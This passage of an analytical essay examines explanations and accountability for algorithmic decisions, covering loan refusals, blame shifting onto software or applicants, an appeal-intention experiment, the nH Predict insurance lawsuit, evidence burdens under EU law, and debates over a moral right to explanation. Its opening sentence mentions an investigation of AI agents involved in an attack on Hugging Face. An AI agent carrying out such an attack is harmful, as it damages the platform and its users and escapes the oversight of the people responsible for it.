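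The conduct in question is also the lender's, not the software's. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the investigators asked mainly what OpenAI's agents had done and why. The answer doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff thought their safeguards were good enough, which a parliament or court would want to know. Bovens allows that an organisation can impose a duty to answer on itself, for example by arranging a voluntary audit, and bad publicity can count as a consequence. This is still a weak form of accountability, because the organisation usually decides how long the auditors can stay and what they can see.

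### When an explanation is worth demanding

Explanations take time and money, so people don't demand them for everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. In their view, society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect that it was. These conditions can offset one another, so a serious injury may justify asking for an explanation even if there is little sign of a mistake.

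Both applicants easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder for the first applicant to meet, because a refusal for insufficient income looks normal.

Sometimes other evidence is better than an explanation. If an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, airlines have good reason to use it even if nobody can explain each landing. A lottery can be provably fair without any explanation of why a particular ticket won. After a crash, though, an explanation of what the system did on that flight may help establish who was at fault, unless strict liability makes fault irrelevant.

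In an early, optimistic paper from 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that AI systems should meet the same standard of explanation as people, so that decision-makers could not use software to avoid accountability. They thought this was usually feasible, and for a loan model it still is, because an examiner can run paired tests. They also recognized that such a duty could lead a manager to reject the more accurate of two systems because the other is easier to defend in court.

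### Shifting the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that post-hoc explanations can lead people to blame the software, or even the person it refused, instead of the company that designed it.

Their argument about software starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats blame as a response to the reasons someone acted on. A program that gives reasons for a refusal seems to have acted on them. Psychologists have found that people blame an agent more if they think it acted intentionally or could have prevented the harm. An articulate explanation may make a program seem deliberate and competent.

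On one influential account, people have meaningful control over a system only if someone understands what it can do and what effects it has. Explanations are meant to give the decision subject some of this understanding, so they can make her look like the person in control. The second applicant didn't choose the lender's rule and can't change it, but if the lender tells her that a longer credit history would have got her the loan, the refusal may seem to be something she could have prevented.

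A company can take advantage of this. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a suspect decision. They also point to American employment law, under which a worker who alleges intentional discrimination has to prove it. If her employer gives her explanations that supposedly let her prove it, she may seem to be at fault if she can't.

Lima and colleagues ran no experiment for the paper. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but this doesn't show that explanations increase the blame. Their prediction is plausible, though whether it holds probably depends on what the explanation contains. For example, "You would have got the loan at a different address" draws attention to the lender's rule, while "You would have got the loan with a longer credit history"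 draws attention to the applicant.

Courts could also ignore whom the public blames and hold developers liable. Lima and colleagues reply that people may resist laws that clash with their intuitions and then be slower to accept useful AI systems. That possibility is a reason to explain the law better, but it hardly justifies exempting developers from liability.

The paper's remedies are more convincing than its evidence. It favours models that people can read over post-hoc explanations, and calls for binding law to set each party's duties in advance. It also adopts a proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues to keep records of the whole process: why an organisation commissioned a system, how developers built and tested it, how staff used it, and what later investigations found. If Birch's board has accepted a written duty to test for proxies before launch, it can't pass that duty to an applicant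 by sending her a counterfactual explanation.

They also suggest that explanations might state that the software has no intentions of its own. This seems the least useful remedy, because it doesn't tell the applicant who did have intentions. The name of the official who approved the model would help her more.

### Explanations and the decision to appeal

An explanation can also reduce the chance that a forum hears the case. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

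| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People's intention to appeal fell by just under a point, but the average stayed above 4, the usual midpoint of such a scale, so they still leaned towards appealing.

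UCD Smurfit School presents the results as good news for courts, which they may be, depending on which appeals people give up. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations persuade ten not to appeal. If those ten all deserved to lose, everyone saves time and money. If the explanations discourage people regardless of merit, about two of the ten will accept a wrong ruling. The reported figures can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't compare correct rulings with incorrect ones, or true explanations with misleading ones. A polite but incomplete explanation might make people feel as respected as a complete one.

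The effect also occurs outside AI. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling than people who had experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, among those who strongly attributed the outcome of their case to external causes. A litigant who is convinced she lost because of a faulty program may therefore be harder to reassure, though the experiment didn't test this.

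Lawyers often want explanations so that people can challenge decisions. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation on judges' use of AI, treats the right to an explanation as a way for litigants to challenge evidence and legal arguments that they otherwise could not. By that standard, a court should check whether the remaining errors still reach a higher court before it counts a fall in appeals as a success.

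People who imagine losing a case also have less at stake than people who have lost one. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that evaluations of AI in the justice system have focused on efficiency and how well tools perform their tasks, and much less on fairness, whether people understand what happened, and what the experience is like for them.

### Who decided in the nH Predict case

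Appeals are also central to an American lawsuit about nursing-home care. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving the hospital, based on a comparison with past patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

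After the program estimated the length of a patient's stay, care coordinators tracked her progress, and doctors working for the insurer signed the denials of further payment. The families allege that the estimate in effect determined the decision, overriding the patients' own doctors. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told coordinators to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the program as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

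The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, they suggest that many wrong denials could have gone unchallenged. But they don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and the duty of good faith that came with it. UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court can examine whether they did. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so his ruling did not establish how UnitedHealth had used the program.

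Feature attribution could show why nH Predict predicted 17 days for one patient and 30 for another, but not whether a doctor made up her own mind before she signed. Better evidence of that would be the instructions staff received, the time doctors spent on each file, and how often they departed from the estimate. If payment nearly always ended on the predicted day, even when a patient's own doctor objected, it would be hard to believe that the doctors who signed had decided for themselves.

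### When one firm has the duty and another has the evidence

UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so a court could look for most of the evidence within one group of companies. Often, though, the deployer and provider are unrelated. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. A software supplier, a cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each have some of it.

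Suppose Birch rents its language model from a provider. The model refuses the second applicant in spring, and she complains in autumn. Birch has logged her application and the model's answer, but as Piernot explains, companies often fail to record the model version, the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the settings and thresholds, or later processing of the answer. If the provider has since replaced the model, Birch can't rerun her application with a different address, and it may be unable to say why it refused her.

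In most American civil cases, the person who complains must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this the burden of production. It filters out baseless complaints, but it can also stop an applicant who can't get the evidence without the explanation.

The law can shift the burden to the decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some areas, including employment and housing, American courts may require an explanation once statistics show that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. European courts have gone further when procedures are opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a Danish pay system that workers could not understand. It held that if a woman showed that women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to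 prove that its system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file of the person who was hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence in her favour.

Neither case involved software, but the reasoning fits it well. The employer chose a system that outsiders could not check, so it was fair for the employer to bear the risk of being unable to defend it. A bank that chooses an unexplainable model is in much the same position.

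Courts can also penalise missing records. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a court can already infer that lost information would have hurt the party that should have kept it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. The inference is easy to defend if Birch deleted its own logs, but harder if the provider deleted a model version that Birch never controlled. Even then, Birch chose the provider and could have insisted on a contract requiring the provider to keep old versions available, whereas the applicant had no say in either.

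The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. For credit scoring, that duty now starts in December 2027. But deployers only have to keep logs under their control, which leaves Birch's problem with its provider unsolved. Six months is also short compared with CK's dispute over a phone contract, which lasted for years.

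The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, including software. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have given courts similar powers over a wider range of claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

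### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

Legislators can repeal legal duties to explain, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations whatever the law says. On her view, a right exists when it protects an important enough interest without burdening others too much. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution.

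Being able to plan for decisions and challenge them afterwards matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the welfare system or the job market. Someone who doesn't know an institution's rules can do neither. Vredenburgh concludes that people are entitled to know how the rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules.

This would give the first applicant much more than current law does. "Your income was insufficient" explains why the lender refused her but leaves out most of the rule. If the lender also had to state and defend the rule, she would see that it treats people with short credit histories differently in district A, and she could prove the breach. In that respect, Vredenburgh's right comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a right to a counterfactual does.

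Critics doubt that institutions using AI can deliver this. Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024) that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases.

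Taylor's objection is strong when the rule is a neural network with millions of parameters, because nobody can state that rule in a letter. It is weaker against the demand for a justification, which doesn't have to come from the network. Birch's managers can say why they chose to predict repayment, why they gave the model addresses and what they did to check for discrimination, even if they can't trace each calculation. If they can't answer those questions, the model's opacity is a poor excuse.

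Judging systems by their outcomes would help the first applicant, because a regulator who compared approval rates across districts would notice the gap even if she suspected nothing. It would help less for someone like Aisha, in Huang and Grote's example, whose bank had recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. Even if the bank's approval rates showed no such gap, she would need to learn what it had on file about her before she could ask for a correction.
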